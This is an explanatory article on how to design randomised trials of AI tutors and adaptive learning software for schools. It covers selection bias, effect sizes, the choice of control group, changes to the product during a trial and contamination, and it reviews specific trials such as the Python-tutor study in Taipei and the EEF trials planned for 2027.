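# Randomised controlled trials of educational AI products: how to design them and what they have found about children's learning

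## What a randomised trial of an educational AI product measures

In a randomised controlled trial (or simply a trial) of an educational AI product, researchers choose at random which pupils, classes or schools get the software. The rest form the control group. After some weeks or months, both groups sit the same test. The difference between their average scores is an estimate of how much the product added to what pupils would have learned anyway.

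Researchers have run such trials on several kinds of product. An AI tutor, such as Khanmigo, which the American non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023, talks a pupil through work in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. Adaptive practice software is older and picks a pupil's next task based on earlier answers. Examples are DreamBox, i-Ready, IXL and Khan Academy's own maths exercises. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe feedback as the difference between the two. An older program can mark an answer wrong and show a hint that someone wrote in advance, but it cannot discuss with the pupil why the answer was wrong.

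Other products are for adults. Teachers use chatbots to plan lessons, draft comments on essays or summarise a class's homework, and a tool called Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors suggestions while they teach. Pupils may never see these tools, so any gain in learning has to come from what the adult does differently.

The use of AI in schools has grown much faster than the research on it. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, by Barnard, Fesler and Loeb, cites a 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND in which 54% of American middle and high school pupils reported using AI for school.

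### The 5 percent problem

Learning software records how long each pupil uses it, so the cheapest study compares the test scores of heavy users with those of everyone else. Many of the best-known results for practice software rest on comparisons roughly like this. Laurence Holt collected several in *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024). In a study across 99 school districts, three Khan Academy researchers reported that pupils who used the program as recommended gained 0.26 standard deviations (SD, the usual spread of pupils' scores), which is a big gain for a school program. The corresponding figures were 0.22 SD for i-Ready, 0.20 for DreamBox and 0.14 for IXL.

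Only 4.7% of the pupils in Khan Academy's study used the product as recommended, which meant at least 30 minutes a week. Holt reports that the share is similarly low for the other products.

If we generously assume that the program caused the whole 0.26 SD gain for 4.7% of pupils, and that the other 95.3% gained nothing, the average gain per pupil would be 0.047 × 0.26, or about 0.012 SD, which is close to zero. A district that buys the program for all its pupils should care about this average.

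A worse difficulty is that the program may not have caused the 0.26 at all. Pupils who put in their 30 minutes every week are unusual, and might have done just as well with a paper workbook. They may be keener on maths, have parents who chase them about homework, or have a teacher who chose the program and built lessons around it. Some programs may also suit stronger pupils better. Holt describes a seventh-grade girl who did not understand the instruction to "isolate the variable" and had no way to look it up, so a researcher watched her click each possible answer in turn. In Washington, DC, the heaviest users of another program, Zearn, were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas, though Khan Academy's study showed no particular pattern across groups of pupils.

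Careful statistics can partly fix the comparison. Stanford (2026) describes an analysis of more than 200,000 pupils by Emma Brunskill with colleagues at the University of Toronto and Khan Academy. They followed the same teachers and schools from year to year and tested whether scores rose when average practice time rose, rather than comparing keen pupils with reluctant ones. This controls for anything about a teacher that stays constant. They estimated a gain of 0.031 SD for a class that practised 6.6 hours a year, and projected 0.085 SD at the recommended 30 minutes a week. That projection is a third of the earlier figure for the same platform at the same dose, though the two studies differ in other ways too.

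Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms* argues that practice is a much more likely cause of this gain than teacher quality or differences between pupils. That seems fair, but a teacher who doubles the class's practice time one year may have made other changes that year, such as putting more effort into maths generally, which usage records would not show.

### What random assignment does

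This problem is called selection bias. Torgerson and Torgerson's *Randomised trials in education* defines it as what happens when the way schools or pupils come to receive a program is related to how well they do. Random assignment removes this bias when the groups form, because every pupil has the same probability of getting the program.

In an invented example, a year group has 200 pupils, 100 of them keen on maths. Without any program, the keen pupils would average 60 points on the test and the others 40. Using the program adds exactly 2 points to anyone's score. In one version of the example, pupils choose whether to use the program, and 80 of the keen pupils and 20 of the others do. In the other version, a computer picks 100 pupils at random, and all of them use it.

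| Group | Keen pupils | Other pupils | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to use the program | 80 | 20 | 58 |
| Chose not to | 20 | 80 | 44 |
| Assigned to the program by chance | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Control group, assigned by chance | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose pupils who choose to use a program outscore those who don't by 14 points, but only 2 of those points come from the program. The other 12 arise because keener pupils signed up. If the program is instead assigned at random, both groups have the same mix of pupils on average, so the expected gap is the program's 2-point effect. Statistical adjustment can only correct for differences that researchers have measured. The great advantage of randomisation is that it also balances unmeasured differences, such as home life, sleep and liking for maths.

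In real schools, some pupils assigned to the program will not use it. In the same example, if 80% of the keen pupils and 20% of the others use it, the assigned group averages 51 and the gap shrinks to 1 point. This gap is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of offering the program to a school's actual pupils, which is usually what a head teacher is deciding whether to do.

The other complication is that a random draw puts 50 keen pupils in each group only on average. A split of 55 to 45 would by itself put the groups 2 points apart, as much as the program does, and about one draw in five is at least that uneven. Random assignment rules out systematic differences but leaves accidental ones, which tend to be smaller in larger trials.

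### Effect sizes, and how big is big

A gap of 2 points means little to someone who does not know the test, so researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores and call the result the effect size. If the standard deviation in the invented year group is 20 points, the true effect is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10 SD, and the misleading comparison of volunteers would have given 0.70 SD.

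For decades researchers judged effect sizes by a rule that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, points out that Cohen drew the rule from a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Kraft gathered 1,942 effect sizes from 747 randomised trials that evaluated school programs with standardised achievement tests, and found a median of 0.10 standard deviations (SD). Kraft therefore proposed calling an effect below 0.05 SD small, one from 0.05 to just under 0.20 medium, and one of 0.20 or more large.

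Kraft has good reason to call an effect of 0.20 SD "large". By fifth grade (age ten or eleven), American pupils improve by about 0.40 SD or less in a school year, and schools account for only around 40% of that. The rest comes from growing up and life outside school. A year of schooling, which takes more than 1,000 hours and costs over $10,000 per pupil, therefore contributes about 0.16 SD.

A gain of 0.05 SD is modest but worth having if the product costs little. School programs that researchers have tested typically have an effect of about 0.1 SD; one study found that free school breakfasts raised maths scores by 0.09 SD. Human tutoring achieves about 0.3 SD on average, according to Oreopoulos and Low, who note that intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil per year. They put the usual range for maths practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD.

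Fixed thresholds have critics, some of whom reject them entirely, and Kraft treats the new ones as a starting point. Effect sizes also depend heavily on the kind of study. Trials with 100 pupils or fewer had a median effect of 0.24 SD, against 0.03 SD for trials with more than 2,000, partly because small trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished. An effect of 0.10 SD in a large trial whose researchers published their plan in advance is therefore impressive, while 0.3 SD in a trial of sixty pupils is weak evidence so far. Kraft also traces some of the field's unrealistic expectations to Benjamin Bloom's "2 sigma" experiments of the 1980s, in which tutored children scored 2 SD higher than children in ordinary classes. The tutored children studied probability or cartography for three or four weeks, and the tests covered only that material.

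Interventions also often fail. Kraft (2023) reports in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* that 36% of the effect sizes from such trials are below 0.05 SD.

### Months of progress

Since few teachers think in standard deviations, news reports and company websites tend to convert effect sizes into "months of progress" or "months of extra learning". The conversion divides the effect size by what pupils of that age normally gain in a year, then multiplies by the number of months in the school year. In Kraft's example, an effect of 0.20 SD in maths equals 1.8 months for American second graders (seven or eight years old), who gain about 1.00 SD over a nine-month school year (0.20 ÷ 1.00 × 9). The same effect equals 7.2 months for ninth graders (fourteen or fifteen), who gain only 0.25 SD a year.

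The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, uses one scale to convert effect sizes into months of progress for pupils of all ages. Under its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023), 0.05 to 0.09 SD counts as one month, 0.10 to 0.18 as two, 0.19 to 0.26 as three and 0.27 to 0.35 as four. Twelve months corresponds to about 1 SD, which fits the yearly growth of young children but greatly overstates that of teenagers. Because the scale uses bands, effects of 0.10 and 0.18 SD both count as two months, while 0.09 SD counts as one.

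The table below expresses three effect sizes in several ways. The percentile column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The test points refer to the national maths test that children in England take at the end of primary school, which has a standard deviation of 7.27 points.

| Effect size | Middle pupil moves from 50th percentile to | Points on England's primary maths test | Months, Education Endowment Foundation scale | Months, US second grade | Months, US ninth grade |
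|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52nd | 0.4 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.10 SD | 54th | 0.7 | 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.30 SD | 62nd | 2.2 | 4 | 2.7 | 10.8 |

The unit used to report an effect can affect how effective readers think a program is. In *How should educational effects be communicated to teachers?*, Lortie-Forgues, Sio and Inglis (2021) showed 250 teachers five descriptions of the same effect, 0.15 standard deviations, without telling them it was the same. When the effect was given as two months of progress, 71% rated the program above the midpoint of a scale of effectiveness. When it was given as a rise in the average test score from 105.0 to 106.1, only 20% did. The paper also summarises Baird and Pane's objections that time units rest on hidden assumptions, can produce implausible values and change with the method of calculation. Yet teachers found months far easier to understand than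 percentiles, so Lortie-Forgues and colleagues suggest reporting months and test points together, which seems a sensible compromise.

The conversion gives more extreme results in poorer countries. Evans and Yuan, in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, estimate that pupils in a sample of low- and middle-income countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 SD in literacy over an ordinary school year. At that rate, an effect of 0.10 SD equals about half to two-thirds of a year of school, and an effect of 0.30 SD equals about one and a half to two years.

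Even an effect expressed in standard deviations can mislead. *A Standard Deviation of What?*, from the Center for Global Development, compares a reading programme in Nigeria, with an effect of 0.42 SD, and one in Colombia, with an effect of 0.17 SD. The Nigerian children sounded out 1.5 more letters and read a third of a word more per minute, while the Colombian children managed eight more letters and five more words. The likely explanation is that where most children can barely read, scores bunch together near zero, so the standard deviation is very small and dividing even a small gain by it gives a large effect.

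### How much evidence there is

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026), the first review from Stanford University's SCALE research initiative, covers 818 papers, 20 of which provide strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of those 20 studies tested tools that pupils themselves use, and none of the 14 took place in American schools.

By November the total was 52. For that update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues considered 868 newer papers, of which 201 used random assignment or a quasi-experiment, meaning a comparison with a carefully chosen group rather than a randomly assigned one. A language model made a first cut, then researchers read the 97 papers that remained or had been found separately, and included 32. Most of the 32 are randomised trials, but most took place in universities. Their results are mixed, and pupils' gains while using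 the tool do not reliably last once they no longer have it.

Five of the new studies of tools for pupils come from American schools, and only two of them are randomised. One compared an AI-adapted neuroscience text with a plain digital textbook among 58 high school pupils. The other tested maths practice with and without an AI tutor among 6,997 pupils in 20 schools. Two of the non-randomised studies compared pupils who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing program, with pupils in standard English lessons. The third traced how pupils' work on the maths platform ALEKS changed after the release of ChatGPT, rather than evaluating a product that a school had introduced.

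The SCALE counts leave out tutoring systems that predate large language models, so they omit two decades of field experiments on practice software. They also stop at June 2026, so the 52 do not include the two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, which Oreopoulos and Low published that August.

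## Choosing the question, the product version and the control group

The Open Innovation Team's *Approaches to developing the education technology (EdTech) impact testbed* (2025), a scoping report for England's Department for Education, estimates that a full trial of one product in 100 to 200 schools would cost about £1 million. Before running one, researchers would do well to check that the product works in an ordinary classroom and to decide what the control group will do instead of using it, because that decision largely determines what the result will mean.

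### Is the product ready for a trial?

Safety checks come before the trial, because a trial puts the product in front of hundreds of children. Much of this checking can be done without children. Engineers can run the software against a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases with scoring rules, and count the replies that are wrong or unsuitable for the age group. The UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, a press release from April 2026, announces national benchmarks of this kind, with hundreds of teachers helping to write the example classroom exchanges and the scoring criteria.

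The next step is a pilot. The Open Innovation Team describes one with around 25 schools and no control group. The pilot should establish whether schools can use the product as its makers intended, what help they need, and whether the product is promising enough to justify a full trial. The evaluators should set their criteria for success beforehand, such as a minimum level of use. Usage is especially important to measure, because a pilot can reveal a 5 percent problem like Khan Academy's much more cheaply than a trial can.

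Pilots also catch technical faults. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested software that picks practice problems for pupils learning the programming language Python. In a pilot with 52 students in the summer of 2024, they found that technical problems kept the problem-picking algorithm from updating reliably. They rebuilt the platform and the question bank before the main trial, which would otherwise have tested the faulty algorithm.

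Some organisations run rapid evaluations between a pilot and a trial. Leanlab Education, an American non-profit, does usability studies of three to four weeks, feasibility studies of four to eight, and then "rapid-cycle" evaluations of eight to twelve, in which developers change the product between rounds. Rapid evaluations help developers improve a product but are poor for measuring learning. The Open Innovation Team thinks six to twelve weeks is too short to capture gains in attainment reliably, and recommended that the government's first studies look at teachers' workload instead, particularly marking and feedback. The team seems right about exam results. A test limited to the topics pupils covered in those weeks could well detect a gain sooner, but it would show less about their general attainment.

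England is now building a pipeline of this kind through the EdTech Testbed programme, in which the Department for Education will commission up to 100 rapid evaluations in schools and colleges. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) will then spend £7 million on up to 15 randomised trials or other robust evaluations of the most promising products, according to EEF's *New partnership with the Department for Education to build the evidence base*. Split 15 ways, that is about £470,000 each, enough for roughly 47 to 93 schools at the Open Innovation Team's prices. The team's rule of thumb is 50 to 70 schools in *each* group, so the programme will probably run fewer than 15 trials, or randomise classes or pupils within schools, which takes fewer schools.

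Small, quick studies produce noisy results, so the products chosen because they looked best among 100 will be partly good and partly lucky. Luck does not carry over to the next study, so the average effect in the large trials should be smaller than the rapid evaluations suggested, even if nobody did anything wrong.

The government's AI tutoring programme has a shorter timetable. It offers up to eight companies £300,000 each to build tutoring tools with teachers, for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and modern languages. Schools were to begin testing the tools under teacher supervision in the summer of 2026. The government wants to make successful tools available nationally from 2027 and talks of supporting up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. At the end of the pilot, suppliers report on their own tools' impact on pupils and teachers. This timetable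 leaves little time for a proper trial before the national launch, and a supplier's own report is weak evidence for deciding which tools have succeeded.

The evidence companies have offered so far gives reason for caution. From April 2025 to March 2026 the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, ran a government-funded pilot of an EdTech Evidence Board. A small number of companies submitted portfolios of evidence, and trained reviewers judged them against set criteria (Chartered College of Teaching, *EdTech Evidence Board Evaluation Criteria*, 2026). Seven board members ratified the verdicts. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'fragmented and insufficient'*, reports that many firms made claims about their products, most of which were "impossible to substantiate", and that the evidence often did not match what schools needed to know.

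Ministers plan a certification scheme with the stated aim of helping schools choose safe tools. Kenney (2026), in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, found few details, and it was unclear whether companies would have to take part. A safety certificate would be useful, but it would not show whether children learn from a product.

### Are trials too slow, or aimed at the wrong thing?

The most common complaint about trials of AI products is that the product will have changed by the time the results arrive. The Open Innovation Team accepts that educational tools, especially AI tools, change faster than traditional research can follow. In the Python trial, for example, the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Pupils sat the final exam in June 2025 and the paper came out in 2026, by which time the model was about two years old and OpenAI had replaced it with better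 ones.

One option is to choose a question whose answer will still be useful after the model is replaced. A newer model may make fewer mistakes in algebra, but a school still has to decide whether the software should give hints before answers, or whether pupils should use it in lessons or at home. Researchers can test those choices directly. The EEF is moving in this direction with ordinary school programmes. Its *Changing how we think about 'what works'* breaks programmes down into 78 components, so that the EEF can compare the same practice across different programmes. For example, feedback during a task includes a teacher commenting on a piece of writing as pupils work on it, a teaching assistant correcting a child who is reading aloud, and a maths program marking each answer at once.

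This helps only so far, because a component can vary a lot in quality. Feedback from a chatbot that misreads one answer in five may not help pupils, while the same feedback from a more accurate model might. So a disappointing trial of an old model is weaker evidence about today's product than a successful trial would be. If the old version helped, and the new one is at least as accurate and patient and no more likely to give away answers, it would be a little surprising if the gain vanished.

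Benchmarks can do part of that comparison. The government says its benchmarks will let it assess new models rapidly as they appear, and running one takes far less time than a trial. A benchmark shows whether version two gives worse replies than version one, but not whether pupils read the replies or remember anything a month later. It can therefore help researchers judge whether a trial result still applies to a newer version, but it cannot replace the trial. A permanent testbed may also speed up trials, since its network of schools stays in place between studies.

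After some product changes, schools should no longer rely on an old trial result at all. If the tested version refused to give answers and the new one gives them on request, pupils are using it differently, and the result no longer applies to the product on sale.

Other critics think that trials measure the wrong things, however quickly researchers run them. Leaton Gray (2026), in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, suggests that England may have "become very good at answering the wrong questions". The testbed will cost £24 million and involve more than 1,000 schools and colleges. But Leaton Gray argues that AI is becoming part of the infrastructure of childhood, and that whether it helps a child finish a task matters less than how the child develops once they no longer need to do the task. The choice of what a trial measures can push aside questions about childhood,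 relationships and inequality.

Part of this is an argument for better trials. Researchers can test what pupils still know weeks later without the tool, which would at least partly address Leaton Gray's question, and the EEF has since announced three trials that do roughly this. Researchers can also examine who benefits, though few do at present. Education Business' *Evidence gap on benefits of classroom technology shown* describes an examination of 56 research reviews on classroom technology. Only four specifically included children with special educational needs and disabilities, and almost none explored differences by gender or family background. A programme meant for disadvantaged pupils, like the government's AI tutors, ought to report their results separately and include enough of them to make those results meaningful.

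A randomised trial is still the best method available for a narrow question, such as which maths program a head teacher should choose for next September. But a six-week trial can't show how ten years of handing mental work to a machine affects a person, and nobody is going to assign children at random to grow up without AI. Questions like that need long-term studies of a different kind.

### What the control group should get

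An effect size is a difference between two groups, so the same product can have several effects, depending on what the control group does. In the year group from the previous section, the standard deviation is 20 points. Suppose an AI tutor gives each pupil who uses it an extra hour of maths practice a week, and those pupils average 53 points on the final test. The table shows five possible control groups, with invented averages.

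| What the control group gets | Average | Effect of the AI tutor | The decision it informs | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 50 | +0.15 SD | Whether to add the product to what the school does now | Whether the AI, the rest of the software or the extra hour made the difference |
| An extra hour of practice on paper | 51 | +0.10 SD | Whether the product is a better use of an hour | Which part of the product helped |
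| The same platform with the AI switched off | 52 | +0.05 SD | Whether the AI is worth having | Whether the platform as a whole is worth buying |
| A rival practice program | 53 | 0 | Which of two products to choose | Whether either is better than nothing |
| A human tutor for an hour | 56 | −0.15 SD | Whether software can replace a tutor | Whether it helps pupils who would never get a tutor |

None of these five figures is wrong, though a company might be tempted to advertise the first and a sceptic to quote the last.

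Business as usual is normally the right comparison for a school that is deciding whether to buy a product, but usual practice varies widely. Many schools already pay for practice software, as the control schools did in the Khanmigo trial in Tennessee, and a new product has less to add there than in a school with only textbooks. Researchers should therefore record which programs the control pupils used, for how long, and what help they had at home, so that readers elsewhere can judge whether the result applies to their own schools.

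Comparing two programs is easy to justify to parents, because every child gets something. But the comparison can mislead if both programs are useless, because the researchers will find no difference and each company can say its product did as well as the other's.

If the control group uses the same product with only the AI switched off, pupils in both groups do the same exercises on the same screens, so the novelty of working on a laptop cannot explain a difference. The maths platform Eedi did something close to this when it compared an AI tutor with its ordinary pre-written hints. But the control version is too weak if the developers also remove the hints and instant marking, because the benefits of those features, which older software also provides, are then wrongly attributed to the AI.

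A human tutor is the most demanding comparison, and it makes sense only if the product might replace or supplement human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports such a comparison with 165 pupils. When researchers find no difference from human tutors, the size of the trial matters a lot, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

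A product may help because pupils learn more per minute or because it gets them to work for longer. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, point out that students in many studies choose how long to spend, so the measured effect mixes the two. In their own trial, 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Students with access to AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Both groups spent the same amount of time on average, so longer study cannot explain the gains. Schools deciding how to use a fixed lesson need to know the effect when study time is the same. If the product is for voluntary use at home, it is better to let time vary and measure it, because getting teenagers to practise more is itself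 a benefit.

Each extra control group lets a trial answer another question but needs its own pupils, so most trials have to pick one comparison, or perhaps two. The Open Innovation Team warns that splitting 100 to 200 schools between several groups would make real effects hard to detect.

Poorly chosen control groups can make a whole body of research unreliable. In *The problem with evidence production on AI in education*, Williamson (2026) criticises the proliferation of "media comparison" studies, which compare teaching with one technology to teaching with another or with none. Many of these studies lack comparable control conditions, so the lessons may differ in much more than the software. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, has published an account of a widely shared article that pooled such studies and claimed large benefits from ChatGPT. Hundreds of papers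 had cited the article by the time it was retracted. One of them was the paper on the Python trial, although its result does not depend on the retracted article.

### A worked example: the tutor that both groups had

Every pupil in the Python trial had the GPT-4o tutor, including those in the control group. Describing the result as pupils with the tutor scoring 0.15 SD higher than the control group could therefore mislead readers into assuming that the control group had no AI tutor.

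The trial covered ten high schools in Taipei, where 1,047 pupils signed up for a five-month course leading to a certificate that counts towards college applications. Chung and colleagues randomised individual pupils. Both groups watched the same recorded lectures, worked from the same bank of problems and used the same chatbot, which was instructed not to give direct answers. Both had to solve a minimum number of harder problems in each module. The control group took the problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, as in an ordinary course.

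For the other group, an algorithm separate from the chatbot chose the next problem's difficulty from four levels. It kept a set of plausible descriptions of the pupil, each with a starting level, a ceiling and a speed of learning. After each problem, it gave more weight to the descriptions that fitted how many serious attempts the pupil had needed. A language model counted these attempts, ignoring resubmissions that only fixed a typo or the spacing. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, found the one with the best predicted outcome, and set the first problem from it.

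At the end, everyone sat a two-hour handwritten exam with no devices. The pupils given personalised problems scored 0.150 SD higher after adjustment for background, with a margin of error from about 0.02 to 0.28. The Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, from the university where some of the researchers work, says that the design isolates the effect of personalised homework because everything else was held constant. That fairly describes what the two groups received, but the trial can't show whether the GPT-4o tutor itself helped or held pupils back, because both groups had it.

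Pupils with chosen problems also spent longer on the platform and made more attempts than the control group, though they completed about as many problems. When the researchers split the gain statistically, extra time and effort accounted for nearly all of it. They rightly warn that this doesn't prove the extra work caused the gain, since pupils were not randomly assigned to work harder. The paper's phrase "without increasing instruction time" refers to lessons, not to the pupils' own hours. A further trial in which the control group had to spend equal time would help settle whether pupils learn more per minute from well-chosen problems or mainly work for longer.

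Chung and colleagues analysed 770 pupils. Following their published plan, they left out 94 who did not complete the exam and 29 who were flagged for cheating. They also left out 154 final-year pupils, because the algorithm started a month late for them and ran for only about half of their shortened course. Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether the algorithm works when it is running. When the final-year pupils are included, the estimated effect falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it.

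The second caution is that the paper equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling by assuming that pupils normally gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD in a year. On the EEF's scale, 0.15 SD equals two months of progress.

### When the supplier changes the product

Naming the model, such as "GPT-4o" or "Gemini", does not identify precisely enough what pupils used. An AI tutor consists of a model, a system prompt (the supplier's standing instructions to the model), the teaching materials that the software looks up, and an interface. A change to any of these may alter how pupils learn. Chung and colleagues set a good example by stating that the model received the pupil's question together with the current problem, its difficulty and the answer, and by describing the rules the chatbot had to follow.

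A trial team should keep at least the following:

- the exact model identifier, including its release date, because companies sometimes put a new model behind an old name
- the full system prompt, the settings and the safety filters
- a dated log of every change, and a record of which version replied to each pupil message
- a few hundred typical pupil questions, for the team to run through the product at the start and again after every change

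Before the trial starts, the team should ask the supplier to freeze the product until the final test, except for safety fixes. Suppliers cannot always promise this, because many rent their model from a larger company that may withdraw it during the school year. In that case, the agreement should specify a replacement model and who decides when to switch.

If the product changes during the trial anyway, it is usually sensible to carry on, record the date, and keep every pupil in the analysis. The trial then measures the effect of the product as the supplier delivered it over that period, which is also what a school would have received. Comparing pupils' progress before and after the change is a poor test of whether the new version is better, because the topics, the season and the pupils' enthusiasm change too. If the supplier is willing, the team can test the upgrade by giving it at first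 to a randomly chosen half of the classes that use the product, though this comparison will detect only a fairly large difference.

Many changes to the software may matter less than they seem to. Alongside their main comparison, Chung and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to one of three system prompts, each written for a different teaching style, and found no meaningful difference in exam scores, though they could have missed a small one. A change in what the software does for pupils, such as starting to write their answers, is much more serious. If that happens in the first weeks, it is probably better to treat the study so far as a pilot and start again.

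### When control pupils already use chatbots

Control groups that do not use AI are now very hard to find. A National Literacy Trust survey, cited by the EEF, found that 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds in the UK use AI to support their literacy and learning. The Open Innovation Team warns that AI use in control schools makes a product's estimated effect too small. That is true if general chatbots help pupils and the trial aims to compare the product with no AI.

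In another invented example, the product adds 3 points compared with no AI, and half of the control pupils use a free chatbot at home. If the chatbot raises those pupils' scores by 2 points, the control average rises by 1 point and the measured effect falls from 3 points to 2, or from 0.15 to 0.10 SD. If those pupils copy the chatbot's answers and lose 2 points as a result, the measured effect rises to 4 points, or 0.20 SD. Researchers who do not know how their control pupils use chatbots cannot tell whether the measured effect is lower or higher than the product's effect compared with no AI.

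Often this is not a bias, because a school whose pupils already have ChatGPT on their phones wants to know what the product adds to that situation. The 2 points, or the 4, are the right answer to its question. The control condition in such a trial should be business as usual, including chatbots, with regular measurement of who uses them and for what. *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, an EEF trial for college teachers, takes this approach. It counts other AI tools as part of the control group's usual practice and records AI use in weekly diaries. It is just as important to ask the pupils who get the product about their chatbot use, since some may stop using ChatGPT because of the product and others may use the two together.

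If researchers need a group without AI, they have to supervise it. Contractor and Reyes ran a one-hour session with staff in the room and asked students to put away their phones, and almost nobody in the group without AI used it. A ban on AI during a term of homework is almost impossible to enforce, and it gives pupils a reason to lie in the surveys. The Open Innovation Team adds that control schools may find a ban frustrating.

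Researchers should not exclude control pupils who admit to using chatbots. Those pupils are probably not typical, as they might be keener than the rest or further behind, and excluding them from one group brings back the selection bias that randomisation removed. If there are enough schools, a better solution is to add a group assigned to use an ordinary chatbot.

### Three English trials planned for 2027

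In November 2026 the EEF invited state secondary schools in England to join three trials in the spring and summer of 2027. The trials will study "cognitive offloading", in which pupils hand over their thinking to AI, particularly among disadvantaged pupils.

| Subject | Groups | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths homework, Year 9 | Gemini in Guided Learning mode; usual homework support | In class, to measure the effect of six weeks' use | Up to 51 |
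| Science revision, Year 10 | Copilot or Gemini in guided mode; the same in standard mode; no AI | Unaided, one to two weeks after a revision session | Up to 63 |
| Biology, Year 9 | With AI tools; without | About three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The research company Verian is running the maths trial. The control group gets the homework support that pupils would have had anyway, so the result should help a maths department decide whether to recommend Guided Learning mode, in which Gemini leads pupils through a problem with questions and hints. But many of the control pupils will presumably be using chatbots at home, quite possibly ordinary Gemini. If the guided group does better, the reason might be AI, the guided mode, or that these pupils did more of their homework. Verian could narrow this down by asking both groups how long they spent on homework and which tools they used.

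The science trial, which the Behavioural Insights Team is running, can separate more of these explanations because it has three groups. Comparing the guided and standard modes of the same chatbot shows whether the guidance matters. The difference between standard mode and no AI shows whether the chatbots pupils already use help or harm their revision, which no company has much reason to pay to find out. However, each comparison uses only part of the sample. Each school will use either Copilot or Gemini, so the overall result will be an average of two products that may not be equally good. The trial also covers only one revision session, and pupils who learn well from a guided chatbot for an hour with researchers present may go back to asking for answers when they revise alone in May.

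The biology trial studies pupils' use of AI tools more than any particular product. A team led by the University of Leeds, including researchers from University College London and the National Centre for Social Research, wants to find out how much pupils learn with and without the tools, and how well they judge when to hand a task over to AI. If pupils judge this badly, schools would have a reason to teach that judgement or to restrict the tools, whichever brand they use. This trial also comes closest to Leaton Gray's concern, though it will follow the effects for weeks rather than years.

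All three trials will need to record which version of the product pupils use. The maths and science trials use public products that Google and Microsoft can update whenever they like, probably without consulting a research team in England. The evaluators probably can't freeze either product, so they should log the model and mode on each day of use and save the replies to a standard set of questions. In the science trial, an update that reaches both modes at once would keep the comparison fair, although it could still change the size of the difference. In the maths trial, an update might improve the guided version and, in the same week, the chatbot that control pupils use at home.

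## Randomising pupils, year groups or schools, and how many are needed

Researchers can randomise individual pupils, classes, year groups or whole schools. Randomising larger units makes it easier to keep the product away from the control group, but it makes the trial much less precise for the same number of pupils.

A trial of the maths platform Eedi, which began in September 2026 and runs until June 2027, illustrates most of the difficulties. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's public registry, describes 28 English schools with about 15,000 pupils in Years 7 to 9 (aged 11 to 14). Researchers at Harvard University lead the study. When a pupil gets a question wrong, Eedi's AI tutor starts a conversation about the likely misconception, and a pupil who asks for help gets a live human tutor. Teachers receive emails summarising the platform's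 findings, with some teaching tips. The control group carries on as usual, and the main outcome is the score on Star Maths, a standardised test.

Each school supplies three year groups, which makes 84. The researchers assigned 42 to Eedi and 42 to the control group. (One field of the registry entry lists 24 and 24, which doesn't fit the other figures.)

### Sessions, pupils, classes, year groups or schools

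The smallest unit that can be randomised is a single session. Each time a pupil gets a question wrong, the software could choose at random between the AI conversation and one of Eedi's ordinary videos. Teachers would have nothing to organise, and within weeks the developers would have thousands of results showing which response helps more pupils with the next question. But a pupil who learns about negative numbers from the AI on Monday still knows about them when the video comes up on Tuesday, and by June every pupil has had plenty of both. Randomising sessions is therefore a good way to improve a product, but it can't measure how much a year of using the product adds to a test score.

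Some trials randomise individual pupils. Staunton and Welbourne's *Action Tutoring Statistical Analysis Plan* describes an English tutoring trial that randomised pupils within each year group of each school. J-PAL's *The Impact of Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning* describes a trial in Nashville in which every pupil used the product. Pupils practised one of two maths topics on Khan Academy for a week, then took a test covering both, so each pupil was in the product group for one topic and the control group for the other. Pupils scored 0.22 SD higher on the topic they had practised. Although the study was short, only 1,130 of the 3,183 pupils assigned took both tests.

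The main worry with randomising individual pupils is contamination, where control pupils get some of the product's benefit. *The contamination checklist*, published by the EEF, lists eight questions for judging this risk. The risk is low for a platform that each pupil uses alone, because pupils can't easily pass on what they gain from it. It is high for a programme that changes how teachers teach, because teachers can't easily avoid using the new techniques with control pupils too.

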